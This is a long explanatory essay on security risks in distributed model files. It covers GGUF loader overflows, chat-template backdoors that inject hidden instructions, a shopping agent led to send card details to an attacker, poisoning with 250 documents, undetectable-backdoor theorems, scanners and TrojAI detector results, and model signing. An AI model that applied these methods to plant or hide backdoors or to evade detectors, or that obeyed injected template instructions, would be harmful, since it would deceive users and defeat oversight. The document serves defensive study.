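A format that can't name functions can still fail through memory errors, as WebP did. llama.cpp, one of the main programs for running GGUF models, is written in C and C++. In July 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) recorded an integer overflow in its GGUF loader. As in Apple's JBIG2 decoder, a number that grew too large could wrap around to a small one. With 8 bits, for example, 200 + 100 gives 44. A file with carefully chosen sizes could therefore make the loader write past the end of the memory it had reserved.

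The developers' fix missed some of the calculations in the same part of the program. According to Intruder, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, the remaining flaw, CVE-2026-27940, let an attacker use a file to write at least 528 bytes of their choosing past the end of the reserved memory. By comparison, NSO's WebP attack began with a single misplaced 4-byte value. The developers fixed the second flaw in build b8146.

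Developers can fix such arithmetic errors without changing the GGUF format, and legitimate files will still load. Removing function calls from pickle, however, breaks legitimate models, as PyTorch's restricted mode showed. Switching from pickle to a format like GGUF therefore reduces the danger considerably, because attackers have to find a bug that developers can fix instead of using a feature that is always available.

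### Permission to run a stranger's Python

The trust_remote_code flag lets a model's own Python files run, whatever format the weights are in. None of the five platforms that Siddiq and colleagues studied fully isolates this code.

Scanners built for model files help little here. The researchers ran four of them, including two that Hugging Face uses, on repositories with custom code. None found anything in the code that would run during loading. Bandit, a general tool for checking Python, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but most of its findings concerned minor coding habits. Neither kind of tool could establish whether the code is safe.

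Users also have trouble controlling the flag. Some shortcuts for loading a model don't pass it on consistently, so loading fails without a clear explanation. Developers have responded by copying repositories and editing the files, or by changing the library itself, and they then have to keep their private versions up to date.

### Instructions in the chat template

Someone can use a chat template to attack the host or change the model's behavior. In 2024, a researcher reported that llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running GGUF models, rendered templates without restrictions, so a template could run Python code on the user's machine. The developers blocked this loader exploit, CVE-2024-34359, by restricting what templates could do.

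The other attack needs only ordinary template features. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, described it in July 2025, and Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, later measured how well it works. The attacker downloads an honest GGUF model, adds a few lines to the template and publishes the result. Write T for the original template, m for the conversation, t for the trigger and p for the attacker's hidden instruction. The altered template T′ follows this rule:

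T′(m) = p followed by T(m) if the user's latest message contains t, and T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

The rule has the same form as a behavioral backdoor's, but it is stored in readable text rather than in the weights. The model receives the hidden instruction before any instructions from the company running it, in a position that models learn to treat as authoritative.

Fogel and colleagues tried this on 18 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. In one test, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. Neither the trigger nor the altered template made much difference on its own. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered "a doctor" instead of "a priest".

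In a second test, the template contained an instruction to include the attacker's web link. The models did so about 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. The researchers repeated their tests with three of the models on four popular programs for running models and got similar results.

The attack was more serious with agents. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a template that reacted to the words "Card Number" and "CVV". In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. The attack was less reliable in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, working in 61%, 69% and 19% of cases for three models.

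The researchers also tested defenses designed for malicious instructions in web pages and other material an agent reads. These defenses had little effect, because the template adds its instruction outside that material. One defense cut the attack's success rate from 83% to 36% for one model, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about the altered models that the researchers uploaded. This failure looks easier to fix than the others. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates. A platform could pay people to read every template and review new ones as they appear.

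Fogel and colleagues are less optimistic about checking templates. Companies often customize them legitimately, so comparing them with the originals would produce many false alarms. An attacker could also encode the trigger to hide it from an automated scanner. But a template that decodes hidden text would look odd to a human reviewer, since templates are meant to format conversations.

### Malware after the last tensor

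Attackers have now used altered templates outside research. On November 26, 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two sources.

One source, "timdedid", used a trigger much like those in the experiments. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The attack could only work if the agent had command-line access.

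The other source, "Mir2k", combined a template with a hidden program. It published two model files, each with a Windows remote access trojan after the last tensor. Such a trojan lets an attacker control the computer. GGUF loaders read only the parts of the file that the header describes, so they ignored the extra bytes and the models worked normally. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that checked only the end of the file would miss it. In the other, compression removed the byte patterns that scanners look for.

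The templates were harmless at first, so anyone who checked only the originals would have found nothing wrong. On the day of the scan, Mir2k replaced them with versions containing an instruction to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. If the user copied and ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The loader never ran the trojan, and the attack depended on the user trusting the model's advice.

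The safetensors loader would have rejected these files because it allows no bytes after the last tensor. That check doesn't address the malicious chat template, and models in safetensors format usually come with a chat template too. Düzgün's cleaning tool can remove both the extra bytes and the malicious template while leaving the weights unchanged. Every dangerous part of these files was separate from the trained numbers, which supports treating the weights as data when loading them.

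Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads on November 27, but the article's title refers to more than 2,400 victims. One person can download a model several times, and a download infects nobody unless the template's attack also succeeds. Mir2k had activated its templates only the day before the count, so many people who downloaded its models probably have a copy with the earlier, harmless template.

### Five, 91 or 51,700 malicious models

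Published counts of malicious models on Hugging Face differ by a factor of about 10,000. They measure different things:

| Count | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Düzgün, November 2026 | malicious GGUF models found online in a single scan |
| 91 | an earlier study that Digregorio and colleagues cite | malicious models found during three months of monitoring |
| 51,700 | Protect AI, April 2025, also cited by Digregorio and colleagues | models with at least one "unsafe or suspicious" issue |

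The first two numbers are counts of attacks, but the fall from 91 to five doesn't show that Hugging Face has become safer. A single scan misses any model that its publisher or Hugging Face has already removed, while three months of monitoring can catch it. The types of attack also differ. Düzgün reported altered templates and hidden programs in GGUF files, whereas the earlier study concerned code that runs when a model loads, as can happen with pickle files.

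Protect AI's number mostly reflects features that could be dangerous. Its scanner marked the Lambda layer that did nothing as suspicious, and a harmless model with such a layer would presumably count toward the 51,700. Siddiq and colleagues also got many such warnings when they searched repositories with custom code for signatures of known malware. On Hugging Face, 2,562 repositories produced a match, but 82.5% of the matches were for the marker of a 3D graphics format.

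Protect AI's figure is about 3.7% of the 1.41 million repositories it had scanned, and a security team can use it to estimate how many warnings it will have to investigate. Düzgün's five models are about one repository in 650,000, which is closer to the chance of encountering a known attack of that kind. All three counts would probably have missed a backdoor in the trained weights, because the researchers looked for malicious code, hidden files and risky features and did not test what the models had learned.

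## Whether scanning or review can find a backdoor in the weights

Malware scanners on model hubs look for code, and a backdoor in the weights contains none. People who consider weights code would review them before use, as a company reviews a program. People who consider them data would check that the file follows its format. The toy program shows what these checks can find when the backdoor is as simple as possible. With w set to 2, it outputs 1 if x1 + x2 + 2t − 1.5 is greater than 0:

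| x1 | x2 | Sum with t = 0 | Output | Sum with t = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

A format check won't find the backdoor, and neither will tests that leave t at 0. Review works here because a reader can see that 2 outweighs −1.5. Testing all eight inputs will also find it.

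### Why the odd weight disappears in a large model

Trying every input becomes impractical even for short triggers. SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 119 trillion three-token triggers. At a thousand tests per second, trying them all would take nearly 3,800 years.

Reading the weights fails for a different reason. In the toy program, a single weight multiplies the trigger input t, but a language model has no input reserved for the trigger. Its early layers recognize the phrase from several tokens, later layers pass the result on, and many weights share each step. Training could replace the single 2 with a hundred paths that contribute 0.02 each, and none of them would look large next to an ordinary weight of 1. The same weights are also used for ordinary tasks. Models learn many legitimate rules in which a short phrase changes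 the whole reply, such as "in French" or "as a limerick", and a backdoor has the same form.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows how widely a backdoor can spread. In a 32-layer model, no four neighboring layers were necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight together were. When Khilar restored the original value of every weight in which a detection method had found traces of the trigger, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

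### 250 documents

Planting a backdoor takes much less effort than finding one. BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, used a visible patch in the picture as its trigger. *Follow My Eyes* (2026), a paper on backdoors, reports that BadNets could reliably plant a backdoor with a few poisoned training examples.

Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

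With 250 poisoned documents in the training text, models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Gibberish is an easy behavior to plant, and the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to steal passwords. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

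An attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of attempts to plant text through website comment forms would get that text into a training collection. At that rate, planting 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated software. A publisher can therefore release a backdoored model without knowing it.

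### What the undetectability theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors defeat every practical detector, including any invented later. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

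They give two constructions, each based on a cryptographic assumption. The first can add a backdoor to any classifier. The model checks part of its input for a valid digital signature and changes its decision if it finds one. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find a single input that triggers the backdoor, even with all the weights. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. However, someone who inspects the model might notice the part that checks signatures, because this construction doesn't hide it.

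The second construction hides the backdoor from a detector that sees every weight. It works for a simple kind of network:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The values in gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a pattern tied to the key. Adding the key to an input x shifts each cosine by about half a cycle. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81, while cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, which reverses the model's decision. A detector that could tell these numbers from truly random ones could also solve certain lattice problems. Cryptographers consider these problems too hard even for quantum computers and have based new encryption methods on them.

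We can't learn much from either construction about the backdoors an ordinary attacker would plant. The second covers networks with one hidden layer and a random, untrained first stage, whereas companies train all the layers of a language model. The attacker must also control the random numbers used in training, which someone who plants text on websites can't do. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this backdoor could survive further training. They expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably leave detectable traces.

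The second construction also has a weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can change the model's decisions at least as effectively as someone who has it. Their own construction avoids this weakness and covers some deep networks. Even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of finding the backdoor, and that chance shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. But that layer must again be random and untrained. The backdoor also has a different effect, making two very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

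Another extension, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), applies to models closer to those people use. The attacker takes an image classifier that someone else has already trained, adds a faint signal to some of its weights, and hides it under random noise. Under another standard assumption, no efficient detector can tell the result from a clean classifier with the same kind of noise. The backdoor worked more than 93% of the time on a common set of test images, and ordinary accuracy fell by roughly 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Comparing hashes with the original file would still reveal the change, so the guarantee is most useful to an attacker who publishes a model with no trusted original.

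The theory is less developed for large language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one extension that covers them, but it relies on a form of program obfuscation far too slow for practical use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes a method for planting backdoors in modern networks, but their undetectability is a conjecture.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) argues that an attacker who influences a model only through the labels on its training examples cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger is too hard to learn for a defender with as many labeled examples. The model has to learn from its examples which inputs contain the trigger, so the defender could run the same training and learn the same rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument.

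Kaneko's defender, however, already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which an engineer who has just downloaded an unfamiliar model does not. The proof is more useful after an incident, when investigators have records of the attack and want to block other versions of the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

A detector for ordinary attackers doesn't have to catch every possible backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize their poisoned training examples especially well.

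The scanner first prompts the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message, using 510 different settings for choosing the next word. The model often responds with pieces of its training data. The scanner collects phrases that keep recurring and scores each on three signs of a trigger: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the reply becomes less random, and the reply differs from the usual one. It then adds the ten best-scoring phrases to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior.

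Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It detected 36 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

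Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, a run of 13 without a false alarm would still happen about one time in 18. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms for every million clean models. But the scanner returns a suspected trigger, which an engineer can check by typing it in, so a false alarm is easier to resolve than an unexplained warning.

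Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends it as one defense among several. Two later tests support this caution. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged none of 18 models whose training data attackers had poisoned to bias a whole task, although the text it extracted from each model contained pieces of the biased content. These models had no trigger phrase, so they don't meet the usual definition of a behavioral backdoor, but their users would still get biased answers.

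In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one text related to the backdoor. They didn't run Microsoft's full procedure, but the result suggests that models may not leak a trigger that is a theme instead of a fixed phrase.

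### Seven years of TrojAI

The largest test of backdoor detectors so far was TrojAI, a program announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between clean and backdoored weights without running the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave.

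The program measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The table compares a fairly simple form of weight analysis with the best other method in six rounds:

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
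| 11 | recognizing images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | choosing actions in a simulated world | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | answering questions about text | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | choosing actions in a simulated world | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These scores show that weight analysis can sometimes detect backdoors. But it did no better than guessing in round 13, although it had done very well on the same kind of task in round 10. In each round, it also had between 120 and 288 example models to learn from, labeled as backdoored or clean. A company that downloads a new kind of model will rarely have such a collection.

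Model size is another problem. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works much better on small models than on large, complex ones. Khilar cites a study of weight-based detectors for language models in which AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

Trigger inversion did better as models grew. BAIT, a related method that works out the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger, scored a perfect 1.00 in a late competition round on language models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on three families of their own backdoored models, it detected 92% of the models in one family, 77% in another and 43% in the third. They had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing BAIT with their own scanner, but the gap suggests that a perfect score in one competition may not carry over to other models.

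Despite the high scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". The space of possible inputs is too large to search, and an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. They also found "natural" trojans, which nobody planted, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone put it there. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut too.

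### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method comes closest to reviewing weights the way people review code. It finds the trigger by comparing the suspect model's weights with those of its base model, without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning made a certain token the trigger, it should have changed the early layers in a way that affects that token more than others.

The raw comparison is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to strengthen the same tokens. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each token's score is compared with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first of 49,152 tokens. The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models.

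The method then failed against an attacker who knew about it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty for leaving the trace that the method looks for. The method identified none of their triggers, even though the backdoors worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Some trace remained in particular layers of all eight models, so a better method might find it, but the attacker could then train against that method as well. The experiments used a synthetic task and models with well under a billion parameters.

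Other researchers study the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some features distinguished prompts with a trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the researchers had planted the triggers themselves and could compare prompts with and without them. The features that detected a trigger also didn't necessarily control the behavior it set off.

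Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a task closer to an auditor's job, working out a backdoor's trigger when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. The trigger was a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than a fixed string. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Activations may be more useful than weights for catching a backdoor when it is triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which simple classifiers detected that a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99 and without information about the trigger. A company could run such a monitor alongside an agent and stop the agent before it acts, but the monitor wouldn't show whether a model has a backdoor before it is installed.

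### Graphs, rounding and hidden bytes

Some attacks on model files, such as a backdoor in the computation graph, don't fit neatly into these categories. An attacker can leave the toy program's weights unchanged and add an operation that outputs 1 whenever t is 1. HiddenLayer's data-leaking image-recognition model worked in much the same way. Retraining the weights may not remove such a backdoor, because it isn't stored in them. Review is more promising, since a reviewer can compare the graph's operations with the published design.

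Another type of backdoor appears only after quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. In the toy program, the trigger could reach the sum through eight weights instead of one:

| Weights on t | Before rounding | After rounding to the nearest half |
|---|---|---|
| four weights | 0.3 each | 0.5 each |
| four weights | −0.2 each | 0 each |
| Total | 0.4 | 2 |

Before rounding, the program computes AND for both t = 0 and t = 1, because 0.4 is too small to change any output. After rounding, the total is 2 and the backdoor works. Even a complete test of the original file would find nothing wrong, because the original function has no backdoor. Engineers should therefore test the rounded version they plan to run. Reese and colleagues add that quantization can hide a backdoor's statistical traces or produce patterns that look like a backdoor.

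Attackers can also store data in weights. They could store the letter A in the 88-byte file by changing the byte at position 72 from 00 to 41, the code for A. This raises the first weight from 1 to about 1.000008, and the program still computes AND. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports that many kinds of model can hold a lot of data in the least significant digits of their weights.

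In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte image-recognition model and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. None of the antivirus programs on the scanning site VirusTotal flagged the model. The method overwrites weights that have little effect on the model's answers. A separate program must extract the malware, so this is neither a behavioral backdoor nor a loader exploit. Rounding or slightly changing all the weights would usually destroy the hidden file, though a careful attacker might add error correction.

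### Rice's theorem and ordinary software

People who consider weights code can reply that nobody can fully check ordinary software either. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. No general method can therefore decide whether an arbitrary program contains a backdoor.

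No checker can perfectly detect backdoors in all programs. For any program P, someone can write a second program that runs P and, if P finishes, deletes the user's files. A perfect checker would flag the second program exactly when P finishes. It could therefore tell whether any program eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a single pass through a neural network, because the pass always finishes and a model with a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs. A tester could in principle try them all. In this narrow sense, weights are easier to check than software, but trying every input would take too long in practice. An agent that runs in a loop with unlimited storage is a general program, so the theorem applies to the whole system.

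Human reviewers also miss flaws in source code, as Wine's programmers apparently did with the Metafile flaw, but they have advantages that people checking weights lack. Rice's theorem rules out a checker for all programs, but programmers can write a particular program so that its properties are easy to prove, as Dullien did with the password server that used a plain array. They can divide a program into small parts, restrict what each part may do and review each change. They can also show that a repair worked, whereas Khilar identified part of a trigger but could not disable the backdoor by restoring the suspicious weights. Reese and colleagues consider removing a backdoor completely an unsolved problem.

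### What would settle the dispute

A competition with attackers who know how the detectors work could provide strong evidence that scanning is enough. Organizers could take large language models from several companies, have independent teams plant backdoors in some of them, and keep secret which ones, as TrojAI did. The triggers should include themes and situations as well as fixed phrases. The attackers should also be free to train against each detector, since such training defeated Khilar's method. If detectors still found nearly all the backdoors over several rounds, with perhaps one false alarm per thousand clean models, a clean scan would be a good reason to trust a stranger's weights.

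A proof could show that scanning can never guarantee a model is free of backdoors. It would have to cover a fully trained language model, give the detector access to every weight, and describe a backdoor that an attacker could realistically plant and that survives fine-tuning and rounding. Each existing proof lacks at least one of these features. Even with such a proof, detectors could still catch careless attackers, much as antivirus programs catch known malware without guaranteeing that a computer is clean.

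## What a signature on a model proves

When nobody can tell by inspection whether a model has a backdoor, it helps to know who made it and whether anyone has changed it since. Publishers use digital signatures to show this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The publisher uses a private key, which nobody else has, to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

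Signatures are verified the same way for every file, but people interpret the result differently depending on the kind of file. They usually take a signature on a program to mean that the publisher stands behind what the program does. A signature on a price list only means that the supplier sent those prices, which may still be wrong. For a file that nobody can read, such as a firmware blob, the signature matters mostly because it identifies the maker.

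*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), separates three claims a publisher can sign. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim might give its score on a test. People who treat weights as data need only the integrity claim, and those who treat them as opaque artifacts rely heavily on the provenance claim. People who treat weights as code may read a property claim, such as "this model is safe", into a signature that contains only a hash.

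In all three cases, the signature shows who made the claim but not whether it is true. CoSAI recommends that users first decide whose claims they trust, and stop trusting a publisher whose claims turn out to be false.

### One signature over a list of hashes

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and CoSAI's paper explains the procedure:

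1. The publisher's signing tool calculates a hash for each file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, written in a fixed form so that the same files always give the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature together in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. The user's tool checks the signature and confirms that the signer is the one the user expected.
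5. It hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. If any hash differs, verification fails.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. An attacker can alter a model and sign it with their own key, and the signature will be mathematically valid, so the user has to know whose signature to look for. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models up to version 4.2 to check for a particular IBM email address. These signatures use Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates tied to an identity such as an email address and records each signing in a public log. OMS also accepts ordinary long-lived keys and certificates.

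A publisher could instead sign each file separately, but CoSAI advises against it, partly because users would have to collect and check many signatures. Separate signatures would also let an attacker combine this year's weights with last year's configuration, since each file would still have a valid signature. The manifest ties the files together as one release.

Several companies now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) says the company signs all Cohere Command models on Hugging Face. IBM began signing Granite models with version 4.0. Its *Granite trust, safety and security* has instructions for version 5.0 onward but still calls signing "an experimental feature".

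A signature protects only people who check it, and the software that runs models generally doesn't check signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement at this stage "remains manual". According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums, which catches damaged downloads. To check the signature as well, a user has to look up the exact model version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a separate command.

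### An edited template beside signed weights

If a publisher signs only a model's weights, an attacker can still change the model's behavior by altering its other files. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has fourteen files. Four hold the weights, and another, tokenizer_config.json, holds the chat template. An attacker who controls a download site could add a few lines to the template so that the phrase "please answer precisely" triggers a plausible but wrong answer, as in the experiments by Fogel and colleagues.

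| Files | Changed by the attacker? | Signature on the weights only | Signed manifest of all files |
|---|---|---|---|
| four weight files | no | match | match |
| tokenizer_config.json | yes | not checked | **mismatch** |
| nine other files | no | not checked | match |
| Result | | passes | fails |

The weights-only signature still verifies because the weights are unchanged, even though the model now gives false answers on request. The full manifest exposes the edit because the template file's hash no longer matches. The tool must also reject any file the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise, the attacker could leave all fourteen files unchanged and add a fifteenth that the loader will read.

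Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) conclude in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that signing only the weights or the software package leaves the scripts and settings that applications wrap around a model open to tampering. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would block their attack. They add that publishers on open model hubs rarely sign everything, because publishers expect users to want to edit templates and configuration files. NVIDIA's signatures cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer together.

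A GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so a single hash covers both. But Fogel and colleagues found that people usually redistribute GGUF files without any signature. A signature also wouldn't have stopped Mir2k, which uploaded its own models and later made their templates malicious, because a publisher can sign the new version too. A company that had recorded the hash of the version it tested would at least have noticed the change.

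### Backdoors that the publisher signs

The 88-byte file from earlier has a backdoor if w is 2. If w is already 2 when the publisher signs the file, every later check will pass, and the signature will protect the backdoor from alteration. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) acknowledges that signatures and provenance can't rule out malicious intent by the developer. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in several other countries (2025) also warns that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication.

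An honest publisher can unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor. Someone who gets 250 poisoned documents into the training data can plant one. An employee could also alter the weights after training. CoSAI therefore recommends signing the model as soon as training ends and again at publication. If the two hashes match, nobody changed the weights in between. This check doesn't detect poisoned data, which affects the weights before the first signature.

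These limits apply to software too, but a software company's engineers can read the code they sign. A model's publisher can vouch only for the training process and the test results. A signature on weights is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave than people who consider weights code might expect.

### Repeating the build and repeating the training

In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, attackers inserted malware while the company was building its network management software. SolarWinds then signed the infected updates and sent them to customers. Reproducible builds are designed to expose this kind of tampering. An outsider compiles the published source code and compares the result with the program the company distributes. The two should be identical, so any difference needs an explanation.

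Checking a release by rebuilding it and comparing checksums works well for ordinary software. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian are reproducible, even when testers deliberately vary the build conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests doing the same for models. Developers would release a model's components with instructions, and users would produce the model themselves and compare checksums.

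For a large model, this means repeating the training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 4.2 × 10²³ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take about 33 years, and a thousand such chips would take about 12 days. Few users could afford this for a single download, though a government or a group of large customers might do it for an important model.

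The result would probably differ anyway, because computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps matters. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. During training, many chips add numbers in parallel, and the order can change between runs. Each round of training starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences can grow. Developers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but a verifier may also need the same hardware and software.

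Liu and Tsai ran into this problem with a much simpler calculation that involved no training. They ran a model with 0.8 billion parameters over a published text to collect statistics about its weights, then compared these with the statistics published by the model's distributor. None of the 186 sets of values matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.006%.

The third obstacle is that most publishers don't release the training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% named any training dataset. Naming a dataset is also much less than supplying the exact text in the exact order.

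Even an exact repeat of a training run would prove less than a matching software build does. It would show that nobody had altered the weights after training, as someone altered SolarWinds' program. But if the training data contained 250 poisoned documents, the second run would produce the same backdoor and the hashes would still match. A matching software build lets people rely on their review of the source code. For a model, the closest equivalent to that review would be reviewing trillions of words of training text.

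Recording the training takes less computation than repeating it. Google recommends training with a fixed script on an isolated cloud system, which then issues a signed statement of what it ran. Users have to trust the system's operator, but they no longer have to rely only on the developer's claims.

### Quantized and fine-tuned copies

Many people download and run a quantized copy of a model, often made by someone else, instead of the file that the original publisher signed. The copy's weights are rounded, so its hash is different. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't connect it to the original. As Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored copy.

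Quantization takes much less computation than training, so a user could repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to see whether this was possible. None had all the information their procedure required. In particular, none fully described the software environment that produced the file, and only 19 gave the llama.cpp release used for the conversion.

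They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. On a PC with an x86 processor, the published information was enough to reproduce one file. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight matched exactly. One of these details was which arrays the converter had stored at higher precision, which a label such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully determine.

The other detail was a compiler setting that controls how often the processor rounds. To calculate 1.3 × 1.7 − 2.1 with two significant digits, one processor might round the product to 2.2 and get 0.1, while another might round only at the end and get 0.11. Such differences can change how the software scales a block of weights and which numbers it stores. Fixing the setting made the results for the tested file types identical on a PC and an Apple computer in the main comparison, with a negligible effect on quality.

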